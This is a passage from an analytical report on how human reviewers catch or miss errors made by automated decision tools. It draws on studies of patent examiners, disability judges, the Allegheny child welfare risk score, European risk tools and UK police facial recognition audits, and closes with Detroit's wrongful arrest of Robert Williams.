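overall accuracy = *sa* + *ws*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*a*.

The terms of the second formula cover the cases in which the reviewer and the system are both right, those in which she correctly defers to the system, and those in which she correctly keeps her own judgment. The table uses invented figures and assumes a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

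| Reviewer | Right alone | Gives way | Right with the system | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With enough time | 85% | 50% | 90.0% | 42.5% |
| Hurried, equally willing to give way | 70% | 50% | 82.5% | 35% |
| Hurried, more willing to give way | 70% | 60% | 85.0% | 28% |

When the hurried reviewer relies more on the system, she regains a third of the accuracy she lost, but her catch rate falls twice as far. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the system was reducing the harm from the staff cuts. If the system were right only 60 percent of the time, deferring to it more often would also lower her overall accuracy, from 65 to 64 percent, a change in the same direction as the drone results.

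### Officials with less time per case

To study how having less time affects working officials, researchers need a change in workload that is unrelated to the difficulty of the cases. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones is not enough, because the busy offices may be in cities with more complicated claims.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, found such a change in the promotion system of the United States Patent and Trademark Office. The office expects examiners to work faster each time they move up a pay grade, and most promotions cut the allotted time by 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner has 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 hours at grade 14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, an examiner has 19.7 hours at grade 7 and 10.2 hours at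 grade 14. Between grades 7 and 12, an examiner's allotted time falls by slightly less than the one-third lost in the depleted office above.

The researchers used records of 1.4 million applications that the office decided by July 2012, and followed the same examiners through their careers. Several features of the system help to isolate the effect of time:

- Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners who cover the same technology, so a promoted examiner does not receive easier cases.
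- Comparing examiners with their own earlier decisions removes lasting differences between strict and lenient people.
- Promotions do not come after a fixed number of years, and some pay rises leave the allotted time unchanged, so the researchers could separate lost time from experience and from higher pay.
- The highest promotions also free examiners from some supervision, but the lower ones do not, so less supervision cannot explain changes at the lower grades.

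These precautions matter because an earlier study by Lemley and Sampat found that examiners with more years of service granted more patents. Those examiners also had less time for each application, and the ones who stayed may have differed from the ones who left. When Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners over time, grant rates no longer rose steadily with experience.

As examiners' allotted time fell, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take especially long to write because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. When the allotted time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The researchers estimate that if every examiner had as much time as one at grade 7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points.

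The study has no independent ruling on which patents were valid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they support this with indirect evidence. Patents granted by promoted examiners were renewed less often and cited less by later patents. This suggests that the additional patents were weaker, though a valid patent can also have little value.

Patent law also makes it easier to grant an application wrongly than to refuse one wrongly. It presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who cannot set out a reason to refuse it must grant it. A shortage of time therefore favours the applicant. In benefit offices, it can hurt the claimant instead, where payment stays on hold until a reviewer has time to read the file and clear the flag.

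Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, studied decisions closer to benefit screening, those of the judges who hear disability insurance appeals in the United States. When one judge retired, the remaining judges decided 5 percent more cases for the next six months. The researchers used features of the appeals process to hold the mix of cases fixed, so judges had more cases but not harder or easier ones. The share of decisions in the claimant's favour fell by 1 percent. The researchers estimate that, over the whole sample, the disruptions kept 16,600 people from receiving disability insurance.

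The 1 percent effect is small, but so was the increase in work. If the judges' hours did not change, deciding 5 percent more cases would cut the time per case from eight minutes to 7.6. The study does not show what losing a third of the judges would do. It does not show that the 16,600 refusals were wrong either, since judges may have been too generous before. A retirement may also affect a small office in other ways, such as by removing a colleague whom the others consulted.

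With less time, the patent examiners became more generous and the disability judges slightly less so, which shows that hurried officials do not always lean toward approval or always toward refusal. The direction of the change was not obvious beforehand. In *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin (2015)*, a case about the disability judges' quotas, a federal appeals court wrote that the quota was there to speed up decisions, not to prod judges into granting more benefits. It accepted that beyond some point a higher quota makes a worker spend less time on each task.

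The two studies show that workload can change decisions when the cases stay the same, and the patent study shows that officials drop the slowest checks first. None of the officials in either study was reviewing a computer's output, but checking a flag against documents that the system never saw is also slow, so it is probably at risk of being dropped.

### A limited number of overrides

Lack of time can also prevent a reviewer from correcting an error that she has noticed. Suppose that agreeing with a flag takes five minutes and overriding it takes 20, because she has to gather evidence and write a justification. With 60 cases in a 480-minute shift, agreeing with every flag would take 300 minutes. The remaining 180 minutes are enough time to override 12 flags, since each override takes 15 minutes more than agreeing. If staff cuts raise her caseload to 90, she has enough time to override only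 two. If a tenth of the flags are wrong, she could correct all six errors before the cuts but only two of nine afterwards.

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how an official should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, an official makes *T* decisions and can override a rule at most *K* times. Each decision is about which of two households gets a place in a housing programme. The rule gives the place to the household in greater need, but the other household might benefit more from it. The official sees how much benefit an override would add, then decides whether to use one now or save it for a later decision.

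Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *n* decisions and *k* overrides left. She should override when the gain is at least

*V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is what she would lose by having one override fewer in later decisions.

Suppose that the rule is right in half of all cases. In the other half, the gain from an override averages 1 and follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare. An official with one override and one decision left should use the override for any gain. With two decisions left, she should wait for a gain of at least 0.5, so she passes up 39 percent of the overrides that would help. With three left, the threshold rises to 0.80, and she passes up 55 percent. A larger caseload with the same number of overrides makes her more selective, which would look much like automation bias in an agency's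 records, although she sees every mistake and trusts the rule no more than before.

According to the paper's main theorem, if every gain doubles, the official departs from the rule exactly as often as before, because the value of saving an override also doubles. Her override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. She should save her overrides if a few cases involve enormous gains, and use them earlier if gains are fairly similar. Under this model, an agency that tells its staff that every error now matters twice as much should therefore expect no more overrides unless it also makes overriding easier.

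Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. They had no computer recommendation. The researchers reconstructed the usual practice afterwards with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. By this measure, 21.3 percent of placements were overrides.

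The odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction fell by 19 percent when 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, freeing places. This is consistent with the model, in which an override has a smaller downside when places are free, but the researchers acknowledge that it is also consistent with any theory in which scarcity affects how caseworkers use their discretion.

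The number of recent placements, which the researchers use as a proxy for workload, was not clearly associated with the overall override rate. The study therefore gives better evidence about the effects of limited places than about those of time pressure.

Calendar patterns provide weaker support. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, as they might be if caseworkers used up a weekly supply of overrides early. But more detailed results show that the rate was lowest on Thursday, and Friday's rate did not differ significantly from Monday's. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in December or June, but the rates in February and May did not differ significantly from October's. A dwindling supply should produce a steadier decline. The researchers also note that households that wait through a weekend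 may be in worse circumstances by Monday.

There is also no way to know which overrides were corrections. A more flexible statistical model predicted placements much better than the short tree, so some apparent overrides may have been ordinary practice that the tree was too simple to capture. Even under that model, 18.8 percent of placements counted as overrides.

### Machine and human errors under pressure

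None of these studies varies both the workload and the source of the error. Hua et al. and Rieger et al. varied the time available, but the advice always came from a machine. The patent examiners and disability judges had differing amounts of time, but they had no machine errors to correct. It is therefore unknown whether time pressure harms the correction of machine errors more than the correction of human errors.

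Time pressure could plausibly hinder the correction of machine errors more than human errors, or the reverse. Reviewers who defer to a computer to save effort, or because they trust it, may do so more when they are short of time. But a colleague's decision often comes with written reasons, and reviewers who don't have time to read them may miss mistakes that those reasons would reveal.

A source-label experiment could settle the matter if it also varied the time, allowing reviewers either eight minutes or five for each decision. It would test whether the catch rate falls further with less time for one source than for the other, which takes far more data than measuring either fall alone. If reviewers catch about half the errors, detecting a 10-point difference between the two falls with 80 percent probability requires about 780 judgements of wrong decisions for each source at each time limit,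 or more than 3,100 in all. Hua and colleagues had 258 for each viewing time. If only one decision in 20 were wrong, as might be realistic, reviewers would have to judge about 63,000 cases. An agency that handles 1,800 cases a day would reach that number in seven weeks, but it could use the cases only if it knew which decisions were wrong.

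## Records of reviewers' overrides in working agencies

Many agencies can count how often reviewers override their system's outputs. A low override rate may mean that the system is seldom wrong, as in the Western Australian trial, so it does not prove that officials approve outputs without checking them.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the catch rate and *u* the share of correct outputs that reviewers override by mistake. Then

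override rate = *er* + (1 − *e*)*u*.

The four invented offices below each override 5 percent of outputs.

| Office | Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left standing per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 475 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0% | 1,500 |
| D | 1% | 100% | 4% | 0 |

Reviewers in office A make no mistakes, while those in office B do no better than chance. Reviewers in office D catch every error but also overturn about 400 correct outputs per 10,000 cases.

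The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If 20 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 5 percent of all outputs, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. A low override rate can therefore indicate that review is weak, but only alongside an independent estimate of the system's error rate.

Researchers can learn more when they know about a fault, because they can compare how reviewers treated correct and incorrect outputs. If an agency randomly assigns scores to cases, researchers can measure how much the scores change decisions. Later events, such as a new offence or a missed court date, can show whether an override was wise, but often only for some of the people.

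### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for its child welfare hotline, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The tool predicts whether authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the tool also displays a flag that the county calls a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

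Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had been shown. Some differences arose because facts about a case, such as the alleged perpetrator's identity, had changed, but the researchers think these changes had little effect on the scores.

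Workers' decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30 percent when it was correct or too high. They overrode the tool by not investigating 43 percent of the cases it had flagged by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all flagged cases.

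The comparison of flags is much weaker than it looks because there were so few wrong flags. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the decisions in a second paper titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and reported the number of cases of each kind, including only 41 wrong flags in a sample of 10,946 referrals.

| | Tool displayed a flag | Tool displayed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag was warranted | 891 | 1,958 |
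| Flag was not warranted | 41 | 8,056 |

If the 57 percent in the first paper also comes from about 41 cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 points, so workers may have treated wrong flags the same as correct ones.

The second paper compares the wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged cases. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged cases. This result (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01, but they consider it a hint of automation bias, partly because investigations of these cases seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. The two papers are compatible, because workers may have been somewhat able to tell wrong flags from correct ones and still have required less evidence to investigate when they saw a flag.

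The cases with missing flags provide far more evidence. The fault hid 69 percent of the flags the tool should have displayed, yet workers investigated about 77 percent of the cases that warranted a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. They declined to investigate roughly 450 of the 1,958 cases with missing flags. Not all of these decisions were mistakes, since workers also declined to investigate a similar share of correctly flagged cases.

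This looks like good protection against omission errors, but workers would have avoided some of those errors even if they had ignored the tool. Before the tool existed, they investigated 65 percent of the calls it would have flagged. Their decisions may have matched the recalculated score only because the score reflected facts they considered anyway.

Workers changed their behaviour after the launch. The investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for cases that warranted a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the rest. There had been no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation. Oddly, though, workers investigated cases with missing flags as often as those with visible ones. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most cases with missing flags still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made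 workers pay more attention to a family's recorded history.

The fault did not affect cases at random, which makes these results harder to interpret. A query that wrongly returns zero can lose information only about families who have something on record. Cases whose displayed scores were too low may therefore have been more serious than other cases with the same recalculated score. When workers sent them for investigation, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high as for correctly scored cases. The decisions to investigate were apparently justified, but workers may have been responding to a more worrying call rather than a suspicious score. Nobody knows the corresponding outcomes for calls that workers turned down.

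The workers had unusually good information for catching this fault. They had heard the call and could look up the correct family history that the faulty query had failed to retrieve. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores or display the data behind them. The researchers think displaying the data might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

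The county's workers corrected many cases, apparently without noticing that the system was broken. A worker who sends a low-scoring call for investigation records only a decision about one family. But a manager could have compared the workers' decisions with the displayed scores for families with long histories, and a cluster of overrides would have been a reason to check the database queries. Separately, the tool gave newborns a score of 0 during its first four months, until the county fixed the problem at the end of November 2016.

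Workers' discretion also affected which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool alone had selected the same number of cases, it would have chosen 66 percent of those involving Black children and 51 percent of the others. Workers using the tool chose 62 and 53 percent, a gap of nine points. The gap was also nine points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers' overrides kept the disparity from widening but did not reduce it.

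### High agreement in Spain and Poland

Three European systems are known for reviewers who seldom disagree with them, but none has evidence comparable to that from the Allegheny fault. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, an organisation that investigates algorithms, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

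That claim goes further than the figure supports. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same 95 percent to a 2014 study, so the figure may not describe current practice. The article says officers can raise a score if they see a greater risk. Officers who raised 5 percent of scores could have corrected every score that was too low if those made up 2 percent of the total, but at most half of them if they made up 10 percent.

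Later attacks would not fully show whether officers were right to change a score, because police protect women according to their scores, with occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels and an alarm button at the highest. If an officer raises a woman's score and nobody attacks her, she may have been safe all along, or the protection may have worked.

According to a text in the AI Incident Database that appears to come from the same audit, officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. A heavier workload does not make the algorithm more accurate, so if the mix of cases stays the same, the fall in overrides must come from the reviewers. The text gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

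Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate inmates' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff consider the rating when they assess inmates for parole or a change in prison conditions. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, professionals seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. Even an upper limit on the catch rate cannot be calculated without a percentage.

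There is better evidence that the ratings are often wrong. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite an external audit showing that RisCanvi missed many people who went on to reoffend. Staff who usually agreed with the tool probably approved many of those ratings, but this does not show that they overlooked evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where the right answer already exists, from prognosis, where some uncertainty is unavoidable. Prison psychologists have to predict whether someone will reoffend, and they cannot check the answer in a database the way an Allegheny worker could check for the missing history.

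A shortage of resources can also prevent officials from correcting a system, as with RisCanvi. To retrain its model, officials need to know which former inmates reoffended, which they determine by applying complicated legal rules to each person's record. They don't have the resources to do this regularly, so RisCanvi often lacks recent data. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a computer program and checked it against the official classifications for releases between 2010 and 2015. This allowed them to assemble a dataset of more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as large as the one behind the current model, and train significantly more accurate models.

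In Poland, job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 percent of people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. If one profile in 20 was wrong, clerks corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

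The clerks' reasons for rarely overriding the system are more informative than the override rate. They were usually too busy to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. These obstacles would keep overrides rare even among clerks who thought the system was often wrong.

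### Two scores for the same applicant

Agencies cannot ethically give officials risk scores they know to be wrong, but they can randomly decide who receives a score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, randomly varied whether the teams discussing a referral had access to an algorithm. The researchers also checked whether teams wrote the score in their meeting notes, as a sign that they had opened the tool. This kind of experiment can measure the effect of access to a tool, but not whether officials would notice a wrong score.

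Another approach uses two models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Singh and Castillo found that such models disagreed about Catalan inmates less than they could have in theory. When the models disagree, a person's rating depends on an arbitrary choice of model, and Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest rating.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether reviewers pass this arbitrariness on to the people they assess. They worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle, using two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. They had trained one model on a single year of past applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applicants, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

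The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about a point and a half. When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

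The data do not establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

The paper's breakdown by the size of the disagreement also subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order where the first model gave the higher score, which reverses the signs of those effects. Correcting this and combining the results for the 7,875 applicants whose scores differed by two to six points gives admission rates of about 4.2 percent when officers saw the higher score and 3.1 percent when they saw the lower one, a difference of 1.1 points with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. This calculation groups the results after the fact, so it is weak evidence of an effect. The effect also did not grow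 steadily with the size of the disagreement, and when the scores differed by five points, applicants did worse if officers saw the higher one.

Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that the officers were good at catching errors. Both scores were reasonable predictions, so there was no mistake to find, and admissions decisions have no single right answer. Officers who ignored the score would have produced the same result as officers who considered it carefully and then relied on essays and recommendation letters. The university also used the score mainly to help officers prioritize applications. A flag may influence officials more if they need a supervisor's permission to reject it.

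### Judges and missing outcomes

The court records that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review contain many overrides but little evidence of when these improve decisions, partly because a judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose that a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants and a judge jails 200 of them anyway. Of the 800 she releases, 80 miss their court date. Her records would be the same whether 20 of the jailed defendants would have missed theirs, which would make her overrides no better than chance, or 100, which would mean she recognised a risk that the tool had missed.

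If the court assigns cases at random, a more lenient colleague's cases can supply some of the missing information. Suppose he receives 1,000 similar defendants and releases everyone she would have released plus 100 more, and 120 of them miss court. The additional 100 account for 40 of the missed dates, a rate of 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for the others. Her overrides therefore at least partly targeted riskier people, though most of those 100 defendants still came to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that economists, including Angelova and colleagues (2025), have developed methods for problems of this kind.

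Overrides can also add to racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where the gap in jailing rates between black and white defendants widened after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

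Some overrides have little to do with accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who generally gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think his youth is a reason for mercy. If he does reoffend, the override will look like a mistake, although the judge never disputed the prediction.

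### Mistakes by people in working agencies

The most similar evidence on human mistakes comes from Maryland, where court guidelines recommend a sentence for each case. Bushway and colleagues (2012) studied cases in which people had miscalculated the recommendation. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too short, but tended to discount recommendations that were too long.

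Maryland's judges seem to have resisted mistaken recommendations that were too harsh, whereas workers in Allegheny County compensated for scores that were too low and may have deferred to flags that were too high. This difference may not depend on whether a machine or a person made the error. A hotline worker may worry most about leaving a child in danger, while a judge may worry more about an excessive sentence. The Maryland recommendations also came from an official formula, so judges may have treated them as a rule rather than a colleague's opinion.

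These records do not allow a fair comparison of how often, or how quickly, reviewers correct human and machine errors. Even within Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged case but not an unflagged one, so many human mistakes never reached a reviewer. The studies also report only final decisions, not how often supervisors refused to approve an override.

The county could make a much fairer comparison by giving supervisors a random sample of past cases, some in which the tool's score was wrong and others in which a worker made a comparable mistake. Supervisors would need to see the same kinds of records for both, and the county would need to establish the correct answers independently.

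## Inspections and documented cases of mistaken identification

When a face search leads to a wrongful arrest, the software has suggested the wrong person and officers have arrested him without enough other evidence. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know they needed any other evidence. Its findings show how review fails in practice, but they do not measure how often it fails.

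### Matches treated as evidence

The inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined retrospective facial recognition, in which police search for a face from an existing image instead of scanning a crowd. They compare an image from CCTV, a dashcam or social media with photographs of people who have been in custody, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Licensed officers have been able to run such searches on the Police National Database since 2013. British forces now request more than 300,000 searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

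Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The forces included the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police and smaller forces such as Dorset and Gwent. Experienced investigators generally understood that a facial recognition match is intelligence, a lead they have to corroborate before acting on it. Less experienced investigators often understood this less well, and some did not know that a match is not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result.

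Those few cases do not show how often reviewers catch wrong matches, because the total number of wrong matches could be ten or several thousand. The forces also differ widely in how much they use the technology. Biometric Update reports that two forces each made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

The inspectors' account helps explain the failures. Guidance and training are mostly for the operators who run searches on the national database, but the investigators who request the searches decide what to do with the results. Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search. The investigators who make arrests therefore tend to know less about the software's limits than the operators do.

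Even the operators have gaps in their knowledge. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, surveyed 779 users of the database, and nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update. Only 13 percent of eligible users took part, so the answers alone show only that between about 9 and 96 percent of all eligible users would have failed to recall any training. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the people who did not reply may well have been less interested in the subject than those who did.

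Training may work better here than against automation bias, which Parasuraman and Manzey thought it could not prevent. They were writing about people who fail to check a machine properly. An investigator who has never learned that a match needs corroboration has a simpler problem, because training can teach him the rule, though he may still not check carefully. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting, and ignorance of the rule probably explains only some of those cases.

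Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that matches are leads and that investigators must carry out further checks. She said the council was already helping forces strengthen training and oversight.

### Why a high score is not a probability

Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, interprets the report as showing that some officers treated the software's probability scores as entirely accurate. The criticism of the officers is fair, but calling the score a probability is misleading, because it measures how similar two images are. The chance that a match is right also depends on the base rate, as it does for live alerts, which here is the share of offenders whose photographs are in the database. If an offender's photograph is missing, every candidate is wrong, however high the score.

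Suppose a search returns the offender 90 percent of the time when his photograph is in the database, and an innocent lookalike 20 percent of the time when it is not. If police search for 100 offenders and 60 are in the database, they will get 54 correct matches and eight wrong ones, so 13 percent of matches are wrong. If only 20 are in the database, they will get 18 correct matches and 16 wrong ones, so 47 percent are wrong.

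Officers who search only when they have reason to think the offender has a criminal record will get matches that are more likely to be correct than officers who search in every case. A new investigator with no other leads may search every time. The inspectorate has previously urged police to search more. That may solve more crimes, but if the additional searches are for people less likely to be in the database, a larger share of the matches will be wrong.

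Keeping photographs in a database too long can also put innocent people at risk. Inspectors found searchable custody photographs that police should have deleted under existing rules. Software can wrongly match a person to someone else only if it has his photograph, so deleting the photograph fully prevents this kind of error, while careful review prevents it only if the reviewer notices. Timely deletion would also have prevented the second mistaken arrest of the same man in Western Australia.

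### A repair reversed within a month

The inspection came after the National Physical Laboratory found in 2024 that the national database's algorithm returned more false positives for some demographic groups at the threshold police were using. LBC reports concerns that members of ethnic minorities, women and people in their twenties were more likely to appear in search results. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

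Police raised the threshold to reduce the problem immediately. This reduced false positives, but it also reduced successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, it lowered the threshold after forces complained about the effect on their work.

This is the kind of easy repair that Mullainathan had in mind, since one change to a setting altered the results for every force using the database. But the change was just as easy to reverse. The officers who asked for the reversal could see the leads they were losing, but they were much less likely to notice the false matches they were avoiding, which would have been scattered across many forces and mixed with correct ones.

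After the reversal, the public depended more on reviewers to catch false matches. A government summary of the laboratory's tests, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, said that police were confident that their training, processes and practices protected people from automation bias. The inspectorate later found that investigators did not always get the training they needed or make the required checks. The earlier confidence was therefore poorly founded, although this does not prove that the bias led to an arrest.

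Ministers had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, but inspectors could not establish with certainty whether it had contributed to any wrongful arrests. There may have been none, or there may have been some that nobody recorded in a way inspectors could trace. To find out, inspectors would need to know which candidates each search returned, why the officer chose one of them, what other evidence the officer had before the arrest and how the case ended. They would also need enough cases to compare demographic groups.

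The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, made by Idemia, for a new national system, which the inspectorate wants running by December 2027. If police kept using the old algorithm until then, they would have used it for more than three years after ministers learned of the bias. At the current rate, they would make roughly 950,000 searches in that time, although some would be on local systems.

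### Audits that few forces completed

Forces are supposed to audit 1 percent of their retrospective searches. LBC gives the police chiefs' own figures on whether they did:

| What the figures show | Number |
|---|---|
| Forces that audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Forces that audited more than 1 percent | 10 |
| Forces that had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Auditors who could not access the national database | 2 |
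| Forces that sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The numbers add up to 43, the number of territorial police forces in England and Wales. If each force is counted only once, 12 of the 43 audited at least as many files as the rule requires. The others may have done some checking, but the police chiefs could not tell from the returns whether it was enough.

A 1 percent sample would also find little in a small force. Suppose that one search in 200 leads officers to take action against the wrong person, and that the auditor always recognises this from the file. A force with 25,000 searches audits 250 of them, and its chance of finding at least one such case is

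1 − 0.995^250 ≈ 71 percent.

A force that audits a random ten of its 1,000 searches has about a 5 percent chance of finding a mistake. It would probably learn more by examining every search that was followed by an arrest but no charge. Some of the people arrested will be guilty, but this group should contain a larger share of the mistakes than a random sample does.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has also audited police use of facial recognition. It found that forces complied better with the rules for live systems than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator asked for senior oversight, more training and clear records of the personal information police use and its source. The difference in compliance is unsurprising, because a live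 deployment is a public event with a van, a watchlist and a team of officers, whereas an investigator can request a retrospective search at any time without anyone outside the station knowing.

Poor records also meant that forces generally could not show that retrospective searches had improved their performance, and they often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the searches. The inspectorate did find better practice in West Yorkshire, where police use a program called FaceReveal to manage and analyse their searches. It also thinks that retrospective searches have reduced the need for police to publish suspects' photographs in the media. Members of the public who respond to these appeals can also misidentify people. Without records of how often each method leads police to the wrong person, nobody can say whether the change has reduced misidentification.

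### When witnesses repeat the software's mistake

Officers in many countries follow a face search with a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at a photograph of the suspect among photographs of other people. If the witness picks the suspect, this is weaker confirmation of the match than it seems, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the person in the image. If he is innocent, he is likely to be a lookalike, and a witness can easily confuse him with the offender.

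The following figures are invented. A witness viewing a line-up of six photographs picks the offender 60 percent of the time when he is present, and picks somebody half of the time when he is absent. If police found an innocent suspect through something unrelated to his appearance, such as a similar name, he is no more likely to be picked than anyone else in the line-up, so his chance is one sixth of 50 percent, or about 8 percent. An innocent suspect whom the software found might have a 40 percent chance, because he resembles the offender much more closely than the other five do.

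Suppose also that the suspect has a 50 percent chance of being the offender before the line-up. After the witness picks him, that chance is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.083) ≈ 88 percent

if police found him through his name, but only

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60 percent

if they found him through a face search. The witness may be equally honest and equally certain in both cases.

If two witnesses judge independently and both pick the man from the face search, the chance that he is the offender rises to only 69 percent. It rises less if both witnesses saw the offender from the same distance in the same poor light. Police could make a mistaken pick less likely by filling the line-up with photographs of people who look as much like the offender as the suspect does. This is hard when the software has searched millions of faces to find the suspect.

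The same difficulty affects an officer who compares the image with the suspect's driving licence photograph. He may notice something the software missed, but he is still judging resemblance. Phone records, a work rota or a fingerprint would be much better evidence because they do not depend on whether an innocent man looks like the offender. If a rule requires only "further inquiries", an officer could comply by asking another person to compare the same two faces.

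### Detroit's restrictions on line-ups

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's surveillance video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a photo line-up to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor, and she picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the video, so she was comparing Williams with the same footage that police had used for the search.

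By Williams's account, he held the still next to his face during questioning, and a detective conceded that the computer must have been wrong. Police still kept him until that evening, about 30 hours after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest. If his account is right, the detective recognised the error well before anyone corrected it, so measuring how quickly officers recognise a mistake would understate how long he spent in custody.

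Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. They also may not put someone in a line-up based on a search alone. They must first have independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime, which directly addresses the line-up problem.

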